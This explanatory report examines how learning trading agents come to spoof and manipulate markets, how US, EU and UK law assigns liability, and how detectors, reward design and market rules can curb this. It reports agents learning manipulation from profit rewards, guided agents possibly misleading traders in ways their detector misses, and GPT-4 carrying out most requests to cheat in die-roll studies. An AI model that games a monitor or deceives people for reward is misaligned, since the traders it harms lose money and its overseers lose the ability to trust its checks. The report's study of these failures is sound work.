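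The case of Logista Advisors, an energy trading firm, shows the use and limits of this approach. According to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025), Logista settled with the CFTC in 2017 over poor supervision that had led to repeated spoofing by an employee. In 2023 the CFTC sued again, alleging that the chief executive had spoofed across hundreds of futures trades in early 2020 and that the firm still lacked proper supervision. On average, his alleged false orders made up more than 80% of the contracts bid or offered at their price level. The defendants answered that nobody could tell these orders apart from ordinary ones in a fast-moving market. In December 2025 the CFTC agreed to drop the case permanently.

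For shares, the SEC's market access rule requires any broker with a direct connection to an exchange to keep controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and breaches of trading rules. The SEC has already applied the rule to trading that nobody intended. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million the following year for inadequate controls. If the firm in the scenario is not a broker, the duty falls on the broker whose connection it uses.

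Knight's controls were easy to criticise because its software failed so badly. A learning agent that spoofs is profitable and stays within its limits on order size and price, so the SEC would have to argue that reasonable controls include monitoring for manipulation. That argument is fair, since the rule covers legal compliance as well as errors, but the firm could answer that it ran standard surveillance and found nothing.

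US futures regulation imposes no general duty to test trading algorithms. The CFTC proposed one in 2015 as part of Regulation Automated Trading, a package of rules it withdrew in 2020.

### After the exchange's letter

The firm's legal position is much worse from 20 March, because it now has a specific warning from a credible source and could find out what the agent is doing by reading its order records. If the firm does nothing, recklessness and failure to supervise are both much easier to prove.

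Spoofing is still harder. Someone can know that the agent cancels most of its large orders without knowing that it spoofs, because honest high-frequency traders also cancel most of theirs. But if somebody sees in the records that the agent cancels its bids as soon as it has sold, and leaves it running, that person has chosen to keep sending orders that they know the agent will cancel. A prosecutor could argue that this is intent, although the defence would reply that tolerating a pattern is different from wanting it.

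US courts treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, a doctrine called wilful blindness. Staff who told the engineers not to examine the agent's cancellations because the answer could be awkward would be wilfully blind, though filing one letter might only be sloppy. The doctrine establishes only knowledge, so a court would still have to decide whether knowledge is enough for an offence defined by intent.

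A firm that investigates promptly and switches the agent off would be much better protected. It might still be liable for the agent's trading during the first nineteen days under the rules that don't require intent.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Article 12(2)(c) expressly applies this to placing and cancelling orders by algorithmic and high-frequency strategies. Neither provision requires intent. Other provisions do depend on state of mind. For example, someone who spreads false information breaks the rules only if they knew or ought to have known it was false. This suggests that legislators deliberately left intent out of the rule on orders.

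Britain kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU. Its courts had already taken a similar view in 2010, when the Court of Appeal held that the regulator could penalise Winterflood, a London market maker, for market abuse without proving that the firm meant to mislead anybody. The case arose under an earlier statute, but the effect of the trading mattered under that statute too.

The firm in the scenario could therefore face a civil penalty for all of March. Its only defence would be to show that the orders had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator has formally accepted. EU states must set the maximum fine for a company that manipulates the market to at least 15 million euros or 15% of annual turnover. Regulators consider how responsible the company was when they set the fine, so intent and negligence affect the size of the fine more than whether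 the company is found liable.

Criminal law puts more weight on intent. A 2014 EU directive requires member states to criminalise manipulation at least when it is serious and intentional. Britain's Financial Services Act 2012 likewise requires that the accused intended to create a misleading impression. Neither would easily apply to the firm's conduct before the letter arrived.

Dropping intent from the civil ban does not entirely remove the need to consider state of mind. The agent's bids were real offers that anyone could have accepted. The most natural reason to call their signal *false* is that the bidder did not want to buy, which is a claim about the bidder's state of mind. Regulators can avoid this problem by relying on outward signs, such as large orders that are cancelled once the trader has dealt on the other side. A learned spoof would usually show those signs.

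European firms also have duties before any trading starts. The EU directive on financial markets, MiFID II, requires algorithmic traders to have controls that prevent their systems from being used for market abuse. Cartea and colleagues note that its technical standards require tests to check that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways. Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* explains that a firm must test each strategy before using it and after any material change. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA tried to reduce differences in how national regulators supervise this testing.

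A firm could run those tests and still miss a learned spoof. If it tested the agent on recorded prices, the false bids would not affect those prices, and the engineers would see only some odd cancellations. But European firms must also monitor their own trading for signs of manipulation, so a month of spoofing would raise doubts about that monitoring even if the original tests were sound. In Britain, regulators can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the area they manage.

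### The argument for changing the law

Legal scholars noticed the gap in American law well before Byrd's experiments. Rauterberg cites work by Scopino from 2015 and by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl from 2021, among others, as early warnings that manipulation law may fit learning algorithms badly. Azzutti and colleagues emphasise the "black box" problem. A programmer could explain the rules in the Coscia software to a jury, but a neural network contains millions of numbers, and its designers may not be able to say why it placed an order.

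Fletcher focuses on open-market manipulation, where every trade is real and nobody makes a false statement. Only the trader's purpose separates this from ordinary heavy buying, so without intent very little is left to prosecute. The agent that learned to move a benchmark is an example. American courts have been strict about proof of intent even when the trader is human. Clifford Chance's *U.S. Court Affirms Economic Realism and Rejects CFTC Bid* (2018) describes a ruling that the CFTC must prove an intent to create an artificial price, not just an intent to influence the price. Fletcher argued in 2021 for changing the intent requirement, partly because people who do mean to manipulate could otherwise use an algorithm to avoid liability.

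Yadav's *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) is more pessimistic about whether a different standard of fault would solve the problem. Automated traders make errors that nobody foresees. Under an intent test, nobody is liable for those errors, and under a negligence test, a careful designer is not liable. Under strict liability, careful and careless designers are equally liable.

Rauterberg, who worked on the benchmark experiments with Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman, thinks the law should depend less on intent. He wants regulators to rely more on rules set in advance and on lighter penalties, and to aim directly at market quality. One reason comes from the benchmark experiments, where ordinary traders made money from the manipulator and so had no reason to report it. Enforcement that waits for a victim to complain would probably have missed the manipulation.

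Rauterberg also discusses the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. The bill would have removed the scienter requirement from the securities laws when someone deploys an AI system, unless that person "took reasonable steps to prevent" the violation. Rauterberg points out that this amounts to a negligence standard. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

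### Do existing rules already cover most cases?

Defenders of the present law can reply that the firm in the scenario escapes liability only if it behaved sensibly and was unlucky. If its controls were poor, it can be liable under supervision and market access rules. Recklessness covers a firm that ignored its own test results, and wilful blindness covers one that chose not to investigate.

This reply is largely right for registered firms and brokers. Warner's bill would not have changed the result for a sensible but unlucky firm, which could have used the reasonable-steps defence. It would have mattered more for a merely careless firm, which is liable today for weak controls but probably not for manipulation. The bill would also have covered firms outside the supervision rules. The person deploying the system would have had to show that they took reasonable steps, so regulators would not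 have had to reconstruct what went wrong inside the firm.

The stronger objection to dropping intent is that honest market makers could be held liable. When the CFTC was preparing its spoofing guidance, the main futures industry groups warned that without a test of manipulative intent, many legitimate practices would be "objectively indistinguishable" from the banned ones. Their example was a trader who places a larger order than necessary, to be sure of covering a risk, and then cancels the unfilled part.

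FINRA's layering pattern shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a market maker bids at 10.00, 9.99 and 9.98 and offers shares at 10.02. Its bids add to the visible demand, somebody buys from it at 10.02, and it cancels the old bids to post new ones. This sequence has all four features of the pattern, and an honest market maker might repeat it hundreds of times a day. FINRA therefore has to judge which cases to pursue.

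Honest traders also far outnumber spoofers, so even an accurate test would flag many honest ones. If one program in 1,000 spoofs, and a test catches every spoofer but wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about ten honest programs for each dishonest one. That would be intolerable if a flag led straight to a conviction, but much less of a problem if it led to a request for the firm's test records, with a modest fine for a firm that had none. The objection is therefore strong against removing intent from criminal law, but much weaker against the sort of supervisory rules Rauterberg favours.

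American regulators have begun to discuss the issue but have not settled it. At a CFTC forum on 28 October 2026, the agency's chair, Michael Selig, asked who is accountable for software that trades cryptocurrency for its users, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Joseph Hall of the law firm Davis Polk starts from a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out on another company without human instruction, and asks what could replace scienter if no person is behind a financial crime.

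The table applies each rule to the firm in the scenario, assuming that the rule covers that kind of firm and market.

| Rule | What a regulator must show | 1–19 March | After the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban (futures) | Intent to cancel | Probably no violation | Possible, if someone understood the pattern and let it continue |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 (futures) | At least recklessness | Only if the firm ignored clear signs in testing | Likely violation |
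| US ban on disrupting the close (futures) | At least recklessness | As for Rule 180.1, and only for the closing period | Likely violation if it disrupted the close |
| CFTC supervision rule | Lack of diligent supervision | Depends on the firm's controls | Likely violation |
| Sections 9(a)(2) and 10(b) (US shares) | Manipulative purpose, or scienter | Probably no violation | Possible |
| Section 17(a)(3) (US shares) | Negligence | Possible | Likely violation |
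| FINRA layering rule (US shares) | A frequent pattern of orders | Violation if the bids were at several prices | Same |
| SEC market access rule (US shares) | Inadequate controls | Depends on the controls | Likely violation |
| Market Abuse Regulation (EU and UK) | Misleading signals | Probable violation | Probable violation, with a larger fine |
| Criminal law (EU and UK) | Intent | Probably no offence | Possible |
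| MiFID II duties (EU, with UK equivalents) | Inadequate testing or controls | Depends on the tests and monitoring | Likely violation |
| Warner's bill (lapsed) | A violation by the AI, without reasonable steps to prevent it | Would depend on the steps taken | Would probably be a violation |

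## Can a trading agent be trained not to manipulate?

Byrd's main aim was to train an agent that would not spoof. He kept all six actions available and used his spoofing detector in two ways to discourage spoofing. Both versions earned good profits with detector scores close to zero. But most of the traders who read the order book still lost about fifty times as much as they did when an honest policy was trading, so the low scores may overstate the improvement.

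Byrd used a detector because spoofing is hard to forbid directly. Each step of a spoof is acceptable by itself, and there are examples of spoofing but no exact definition to program. By contrast, the designer of a walking robot can rule out any movement that would tip it over.

### Shrinking the reward

The first method, reward shaping, changes the number the agent learns from. When the agent sells at a profit, the detector scores its last 20 orders and cancellations, and the program reduces the reward to match:

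$$r' = r\,(1-\Theta)$$

Here *r* is the original reward and *Θ* is the detector's score, from 0 to 1.

If the agent makes 9 dollars from a spoof that scores 0.9, its reward is only 0.90. An honest trade that makes 3 dollars and scores 0.05 earns a reward of 2.85, so the agent learns to prefer the honest trade.

Because the reduction is a percentage, a big enough profit can outweigh it. A spoof that made 30 dollars with the same score of 0.9 would earn a reward of 3.00 and beat the honest trade. In Byrd's market, the fixed spoofing policy made 94 times as much per day as the honest one. If the gap per trade was similar, a spoof had to score about 0.99 before honest trading earned a higher reward. Typical spoofs may well have scored that high, but one that scored 0.9 would still have earned more than an honest trade.

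### Changing the odds of each action

The second method, action reranking, leaves the reward alone. Byrd adapted it from research on agents that learn acceptable behaviour from stories and apply it in text-based games. Before each move, the program adds each possible action in turn to the agent's recent history and scores the result. It then lowers the value of any action that would make the history look like spoofing:

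$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)\,(1-\Theta_a)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,j)\,(1-\Theta_j)}}$$

*P* is the chance of choosing action *a*, *Q* is the value in the agent's table, and *Θ*ₐ is the score the history would have after that action. Without the scores, this is ordinary Boltzmann exploration.

Here is an invented case in which the agent already holds shares:

| Action | Value in table | Usual chance | Score after action | Reduced value | New chance |
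|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place bids | 4 | 67% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 7% |
| Sell | 3 | 24% | 0.1 | 2.7 | 66% |
| Do nothing | 2 | 9% | 0.1 | 1.8 | 27% |

The method discourages suspicious actions but never bans them. Even with a score of 1, the agent would place the bids about 5% of the time. The formula also has the opposite effect when an action's value is negative. An action worth −2 with a score of 0.9 rises to −0.2, so the score makes the agent more likely to choose it. Negative values are possible in Byrd's set-up because the agent can lose money and pays for every message.

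Reranking also needs the detector to run for as long as the agent trades. The agent's table still records the full profit from any spoof it tries, so spoofing could return if someone switched the detector off. With reward shaping, the table records the reduced reward instead.

### What the guidance changed

The table compares the two guided agents with the earlier ones, in dollars per trader per day.

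| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Fastest book reader | Each of the other nine | Each value trader | Each random trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | 1,985 | −1,654 | −30 | 55 |
| Fixed spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −14,827 | −158,853 | 531 | 2,261 |
| Unguided learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −214,718 | −756,587 | 3,413 | 10,510 |
| Reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −10,882 | −86,130 | 263 | 1,268 |
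| Action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −12,070 | −83,964 | 227 | 1,263 |

The unguided learner's profit figure is for bids of 2,500 shares, while its score is an average over six bid sizes. The guided agents made about a third of that profit. This comparison makes them look somewhat too good, because the unguided learner made twice as much with bids of 1,500 shares as with bids of 2,500.

Guidance reduced the nine slower book readers' losses to the agent by 89% and eliminated the agent's own rare but very large losses.

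### Did the agents stop misleading other traders?

Byrd concludes that the guided agents made good profits "without learning to spoof". Yet they earned about forty times as much as the honest policy, and the nine slower book readers each lost about 84,000 to 86,000 dollars a day, compared with 1,654 when the honest policy was trading. Value traders lost a little when the honest policy was trading but gained when either the guided agents or the spoofers were. Most of these profits and losses resemble those under the fixed spoofing policy, but are about half as large.

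The reranking agent may have spoofed only occasionally. If it had behaved like the unguided learner 6% of the time and like the honest policy otherwise, its average score would have been close to the observed one. But it would have made only about $4,000 a day, and the slower book readers would have lost about $45,000 each. Occasional spoofing can therefore explain half of the slower book readers' losses but less than a fifth of the agent's profit.

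The agents may also have found a better honest strategy. Unlike the fixed honest policy, they could bid below the market and buy more cheaply. Book readers react to a large bid whether or not the bidder wants it to trade, so a sincere bid could also cost them money.

The least reassuring possibility is that the agents learned to mislead traders in ways that did not resemble the detector's examples. All of those examples came from variations of one program, and training favoured any profitable sequence with a low score, so the score can't rule this out. Data on how often the agents' bids traded and when they cancelled the rest, as in the Coscia case, would be more informative. A second detector, built from different examples and kept out of training, would also help.

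Byrd acknowledges that he treats a high score as equivalent to spoofing and that guidance "can only inhibit behavior that it recognizes". He recommends combining several detectors. *The Agentic Regulator*, which he co-wrote, suggests that a firm could also run a detector on the combined orders of all its agents without feeding the score back into training. The score would then remain useful as a test. Language models do not yet seem the best detectors, since Luo and colleagues found that even the strongest did worse at surveillance than a conventional detector trained on labelled examples and given the same evidence. Manipulators and detectors can adapt to each other, so one good test result is not lasting proof that a firm's agents do not manipulate.

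### Limits on what the agent can do

An agent that cannot place limit orders cannot spoof. Under this restriction, Byrd's learner made $405 a day, about 2% of what the guided agents made. A market maker could not work under such a ban.

A narrower rule would forbid the agent to sell while it has bids open. Byrd's honest policy already follows this rule, but a market maker normally has orders on both sides, so it couldn't follow the rule either. The rule also wouldn't prevent the strategy in the model by Cartea and colleagues, where the large bid expires before the agent sells. To prevent that, the agent would have to wait before selling once its bids were gone.

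Two recent designs enforce limits outside the part of the agent that learns. *TT-DAC-PS* (2026) puts a hard cap on how many shares an agent can trade at each step as it carries out a large order in pieces. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) adds a safety layer to an agent that trades to offset risk, so that its trades satisfy constraints written as equations. This approach works well for position limits, which a program can check before each trade. Spoofing is much harder to write as an equation, and *Tail-Safe Hedging* leaves it out of its model.

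Limits on trading speed look more promising against manipulation through real trades. The two-speed schedule in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* buys slowly and sells quickly, which gives it an expected profit of 0.00104. If the agent had to sell as slowly as it bought, the same formula would give a profit of at most about 0.00002. However, such a limit would also prevent an honest trader from getting out of a falling market quickly.

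Any exemption from the cap would need care. At the final step, the agent in *TT-DAC-PS* must sell whatever it still holds. If an agent could both buy and sell, an uncapped final sale would allow the fast exit that makes this manipulation profitable.

Limits can also interfere with ordinary trading. In simulations by Nandi and colleagues, a set of order limits reduced the number of trades a language-model market maker made by about 15%.

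### What the reward counts

The simplest way to prevent benchmark manipulation is to exclude outside contracts from the reward, since the agent that Shearer and Rauterberg studied had no other reason to overpay.

A firm may not have to exclude the contracts from the reward completely. In the earlier example, the manipulator held 1,000 contracts and total trading came to 110 shares, so overpaying is profitable only if the reward counts more than 110 of the contracts, or 11%. This threshold falls when trading volume falls, so the firm would have to choose a fraction low enough for the quietest trading day.

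The drawback is that the agent might add to risks the firm already has elsewhere, so somebody else at the firm would have to manage the combined risk.

A firm could train an agent on recorded prices and add a charge that grows with the size of each trade, to stop it from learning to profit from its own price impact. But the agent would never learn that a large purchase can make its next purchase more expensive, so it would probably carry out large orders less well.

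A heavier penalty on inventory could in theory prevent spoofing too, but García Arenas's estimates suggest that the penalty needed may be so high that the agent would hardly make markets.

### Testing in a market that reacts

The tests that European firms must already run can reveal spoofing only if the test market has traders who respond to orders. A firm could run the same simulated market with and without the agent, as Mizuta did, and compare the prices and how much each group of traders lost. It could then repeat the test with the agent's large bids removed. If the agent's profit fell sharply even though those bids rarely traded, they were probably working as false signals.

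Rare manipulation would still be easy to miss. Byrd tested each type of learning agent over 100 market days. An agent that manipulated at random on one day in a hundred would have a 37% chance of completing such a test without manipulating. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 days of testing.

Simulating more days would not help if the simulated traders behaved differently from real ones. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, add that a simulation only samples what could happen under a market's rules. They propose describing those rules mathematically, so that researchers can prove that some properties hold for every possible sequence of orders. Such a proof could show that an exchange always follows its order of priority, but not that nobody will profit from manipulation, because that also depends on how traders behave.

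### Changing the market

A firm that trains its agent not to manipulate gives up profit that its competitors can still make. Exchange rules, by contrast, apply to everyone. Inverso and colleagues argue that well-behaved agents may not be enough if the market rewards bad behaviour.

One option is to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that these collect orders over a short interval and clear them together at a single price. The orders are sealed, so a false one cannot mislead anybody during the interval, but it could afterwards if the exchange publishes unfilled orders. In *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022) found that markets of this kind reduce both the frequency and the impact of spoofing.

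*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) argues that batch auctions can leave traders worse off than a good continuous market, because traders have to wait and cannot be sure their orders will trade. Prices go out of date if the interval between auctions is long, and fast traders keep some of their advantage if it is very short. The benefits may also depend on who is trading. In simulations described in *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), batch clearing no longer protected slow traders when the agents were Claude language models. Traders can also still move the price in a batch auction with a large genuine purchase.

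A smaller change is to delay market orders by a random amount of time. Ladley, Oriol and Veryzhenko report in *How to Tackle Spoofing Through Market Design* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that this made spoofing less attractive in their simulations without harming the market overall. They warn against generalising from the result. A spoofer like Byrd's agent would have to leave its false bids open while its sale was delayed, and other traders might fill them. The delay would be less effective against spoofers who sell with limit orders.

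Exchanges could also charge for cancelled orders, but the charge could easily penalize honest traders. In the Brent trade described earlier, Coscia made 340 dollars and cancelled 570 contracts, so a charge of 60 cents per cancelled contract would have wiped out his profit. He cancelled about 17 contracts for each of the 34 he traded. An honest high-frequency trader who cancels 98% of their orders, all of the same size, cancels 49 contracts for each one traded. At 60 cents each, those cancellations would cost about 29 dollars, more than the whole spread of 20 dollars. An exchange could waive the charge when the price has moved since the trader placed the order, but a successful spoof also moves the price, so it could qualify for the waiver.

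## Does delegating the pursuit of profit make rule-breaking more likely?

Delegating the pursuit of profit to a learning agent probably makes rule-breaking more likely when the agent's reward leaves out the penalty for breaking the rules, or when the people who set the goal would rather not know how the agent meets it. A firm can avoid both conditions, and it might then see fewer violations than it would with human traders. No study seems to have compared how often people and learning agents manipulate the same market.

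### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the worry goes like this:

1. A person who could profit from spoofing weighs the gain against the chance and size of a punishment.
2. Some people also refuse on principle, even when spoofing would pay.
3. Training on profit takes account only of what the reward counts. A fine, a prison sentence or a moral rule that is missing from the reward has no effect on the agent's policy.
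4. If spoofing earns more than honest trading and the reward includes no penalty, spoofing is simply the better strategy, and an agent that tries it will tend to keep it.

The second step assumes that spoofing is wrong for some reason besides being illegal. Hersch argues for this view in *You Can Bluff but You Should Not Spoof*. He rejects the comparison with bluffing at poker, partly because speculative trading plays an important economic role and poker does not. A trader who agreed with him would have a reason not to spoof even with no chance of getting caught.

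Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, raised this worry before anyone had trained an agent that spoofed. In *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (2016), he ranked the possible behaviours of trading agents by aggressiveness. The mildest agent only looks for profitable price differences between markets. The next moves prices to widen those differences, for example by spoofing. A more aggressive agent creates new opportunities, such as new financial instruments, and the most aggressive subverts markets maliciously. A reward based only on profit does not distinguish the first kind of behaviour from the others.

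Wellman and Uday Rajan discussed the ethical side in a 2017 paper. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge write in *Editor's Introduction* that the paper presents trading as a useful test case for regulating autonomous agents in general, since regulators already struggle to separate legitimate innovation from manipulation. The editors add that an agent's behaviour is hard to predict and that it is unclear what would count as intentional. This argument is conceptual, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents would break the rules.

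### A spoofer who expects a fine

Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, calculate what a profit-seeking trader would do if the penalty did count. An investor has five minutes to sell 30 Intel shares. The investor can sell immediately with market orders, wait with limit orders at the best ask, and post false bids to make the order book buy-heavy. The best strategy maximises

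$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{sale proceeds}-\phi_q\int_0^T Q_t^2\,dt-\phi_f\int_0^T c_t\,dt\right]$$

where *Q* is the number of shares still held and *c* is 1 while the investor is spoofing and 0 otherwise. The first penalty discourages holding shares for long. The second is the expected fine, which grows by *φ*_f for every second of spoofing.

The table shows averages over 10,000 simulations.

| Expected fine per second of spoofing | Shares sold with limit orders | Shares sold with market orders | Shares bought through false bids | Proceeds before any fine (dollars) |
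|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 | 3,011.82 |
| 2.7 cents | 15.7 | 18.8 | 4.5 | 3,006.76 |
| 4 cents | 5.9 | 24.1 | 0 | 2,999.69 |

With an expected fine of 4 cents a second, the investor never spoofs, and the results match those of an investor who cannot spoof. The investor has the same goal in every row, and only the fine changes.

The exact threshold means little, however, because it depends on how much the model assumes false bids raise the price. Spoofing without a fine adds 12.13 dollars. The paper's figures for the spread and fees suggest that only about 27 cents of that comes from cheaper trading, half from using fewer market orders and half from reselling the shares bought through false bids. Nearly all the rest comes from a rise in the price, because the model assumes that false bids push the price up just as genuine demand does. The price rises by 52 cents in five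 minutes in the simulations, although the rates printed in the paper imply a rise of at most 31 cents. If false bids raised the price less than they do in the simulations, a smaller fine would deter the investor.

### When the fine is too rare to matter

The model charges a steady expected fine, but real fines are large and rare. Suppose an honest trade earns 3 dollars, a spoof earns 9, and the fine for spoofing is 1,000. If regulators punish a share *p* of spoofs, spoofing is the better choice whenever

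$$9-1000\,p>3$$

If one spoof in 100 is punished, the average spoof loses a dollar and honest trading is better. If one in 1,000 is punished, the average spoof still earns 8 dollars, so spoofing remains the best action even when the reward includes the fine. Honest trading becomes the better choice when the rate rises above six in 1,000.

Nobody knows what share of spoofers regulators catch. In the Treasury futures case, the $200,000 fine came to about $4,000 for each alleged spoof. If regulators caught only one such trader in 100, the average penalty would be $40 per spoof, which a large trade could easily earn back.

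A learning agent might also underestimate a fine that is large enough to deter a well-informed person. Suppose a spoof earns 9 dollars, the fine is 10,000 dollars, and regulators punish one spoof in 1,000. The average penalty is 10 dollars per spoof, so spoofing loses money on average. But an agent that spoofs 100 times during training has a 90% chance of never paying the fine, in which case it would learn that a spoof is worth 9 dollars.

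Delay causes a similar problem. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a million-dollar fine that arrives 100 steps after a spoof lowers the spoof's value by only about 27 dollars. Real fines can take years, and by then the firm may have replaced the agent.

A designer can avoid both problems by applying the average penalty every time the agent spoofs, as Cartea and colleagues do. The training program must then detect each spoof as it happens, which brings back all the weaknesses of spoofing detectors.

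The simulations give good evidence that leaving a spoofing penalty out of the reward affects how an agent trades. Byrd's agent learned to spoof without such a penalty, and adding one based on his detector greatly reduced the behaviour that the detector recognised. There is no comparable evidence on how often trading firms leave such penalties out.

### Choosing strategies by their results

A firm can also end up with manipulative programs by keeping whichever ones make the most money. Suppose it tests 100 strategies, five of which spoof, and all five are among the ten most profitable. If the firm keeps only those ten, the share of strategies that spoof rises from 5% to 50%, even though nobody chose them for spoofing.

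*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a simple policy on a reward that depended on the hidden quality of each action, and they tracked a trait that was not part of the reward. The trait became more common during training if it tended to accompany high quality, and rarer if it tended to accompany low quality. The results followed the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with success.

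The researchers built that correlation into the experiment. In a real market, manipulation would spread this way only if it were correlated with higher profit, and the Apple estimates discussed earlier suggest an advantage of about 13% at most. Chance could easily hide a difference that small in a short test.

People also select other people by results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which participants chose agents to decide how much money to give away, and tended to choose those who gave the least. A bank that promotes its most profitable traders might likewise promote a few spoofers. Mizuta's search differs mainly in scale, since it ran 15 million market simulations and no bank could try out that many traders.

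Examples from outside finance suggest that delegating the pursuit of profit may make rule-breaking more likely. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions profit-maximising ride-hailing software that urged drivers to relocate, which created artificial shortages and raised fares, and a rent-setting program involved in price-fixing. But it isn't clear that either program learned its tactic without help from its designers.

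### Principals who would rather not know

The best evidence about the people who delegate comes from experiments by Köbis and colleagues. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average and reporting all sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a program report for them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

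| Who reported, and how the participant gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reported the rolls | 95% |
| A program, after the participant wrote a rule for every roll | About 75% |
| A program, after the participant chose its training data | About 50% |
| A program, after the participant set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. In a second, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and those who did showed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it.

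The die-roll game differs from trading, however, because lying was the only way to earn more than an accurate report would. Turning the dial towards profit was therefore a request to cheat. Trading firms have many lawful ways to make money, and most that set a profit goal are not asking for anything improper. The experiment is a better guide to a firm that has seen warning signs and chooses not to investigate, although even that comparison is limited because the stakes were a few cents and nobody risked a fine.

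How vague an instruction is may matter more than whether it goes to a machine or a person. In a further experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a language model. There was no clear evidence that they asked the model to cheat more than the person. A manager could probably get the same moral distance by giving a human trader an ambitious profit target.

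*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that human agents carried out 42% of the requests to cheat fully in a die-roll game, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most.

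The models in this study are old, and some newer ones refused every time in the insider-trading tests. But Byrd's agent could not refuse, because it could only place orders, cancel them or do nothing. Replacing a human trader with such a program removes one person who might have objected.

### When everyone thinks someone else has checked

At a trading firm, one team might write the reward, another might build the simulated market, and a manager might approve the finished agent. Each could sincerely believe that someone else had checked for manipulation. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development notes that people behave less honestly when someone else carries out the act, which is consistent with this worry, but nobody seems to have tested for this effect in teams that build trading agents.

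The problem can also arise with software that doesn't learn. Sarao hired programmers to build his spoofing software, and prosecutors failed to convict the one they put on trial. But involving more people can make misconduct easier to expose, as when Coscia's programmer testified against him.

### The case for expecting fewer violations

Human traders have spoofed for years despite knowing the penalties. Williams and Skrzypacz point out that the 2020 penalty against JPMorgan covered eight years of manipulation. This weakens the first two steps of the argument, because neither fear of punishment nor conscience stopped those traders. A test of the argument would have to compare learning agents with real traders, some of whom cheat.

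An employee who spoofs may want a bigger bonus and have good reason to deceive the compliance department. A simple agent like Byrd's receives no bonus and cannot lie about its orders, and an investigator can read its policy because it is a table.

A firm can also test software in ways it could never test an employee. It can run the same agent through thousands of simulated days and log every order, change to the reward and retraining.

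Testing catches only the problems that the test covers. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, Knight Capital's software passed its safety tests before the disaster of August 2012. It failed when the firm deployed it and activated the wrong program.

Firms have a financial motive to control their agents. Boddington and colleagues note that a badly behaved agent can be very expensive, and that people's dislike of losses is a strong incentive to deal with the risk. That incentive works well against failures that lose money, like Knight's, but much less well against profitable spoofing, because the firm's accounts show no problem until a regulator steps in.

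Lastly, a firm can put compliance into the agent's objective. Doing so changed the behaviour of Byrd's guided agents a great deal, although other traders' losses remained suspiciously high. A firm can copy a successful correction to every agent it runs, whereas it has to persuade employees one by one. But copying spreads mistakes just as easily, and Wellman lists the ability to replicate a method across markets among the differences between trading algorithms and people.

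Some experiments also count against the idea that delegation generally makes people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation increased prosocial behavior in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants behaved about as considerately whether another player had chosen to delegate to a language model or the model had taken over at random. These games measured cooperation, so they provide little evidence about breaking rules for profit.

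Delegation gives a careful firm better tools for preventing manipulation, but in a careless firm it removes a human trader who might have objected. The legal and commercial pressure on firms to use those tools therefore matters at least as much as the learning method.

### Designed and learned spoofing compared

| | Spoofing designed by a person | Spoofing learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the sequence | A trader, who described it to a programmer | Nobody directly; training found it among the actions, rewards and simulated traders that the designers chose |
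| What records exist | Order records, source code, specifications and emails about the purpose | Order records, reward code, training logs, model versions and test results, but perhaps nothing about a purpose |
| What deterrence acts on | The trader's fear of fines, prison and a trading ban | The firm's decisions about rewards, testing and monitoring; the agent itself only if its reward includes the penalty |
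| How it can be stopped | Switch off the program and punish or ban the trader | Switch off the agent, then change its reward, actions or training market before retraining |

The last row matters because deleting a learned policy does not remove what produced it. A new agent trained with the same reward in the same simulated market may learn to spoof too. Sarao's trading ban, by contrast, removed the person who kept asking for spoofing software.

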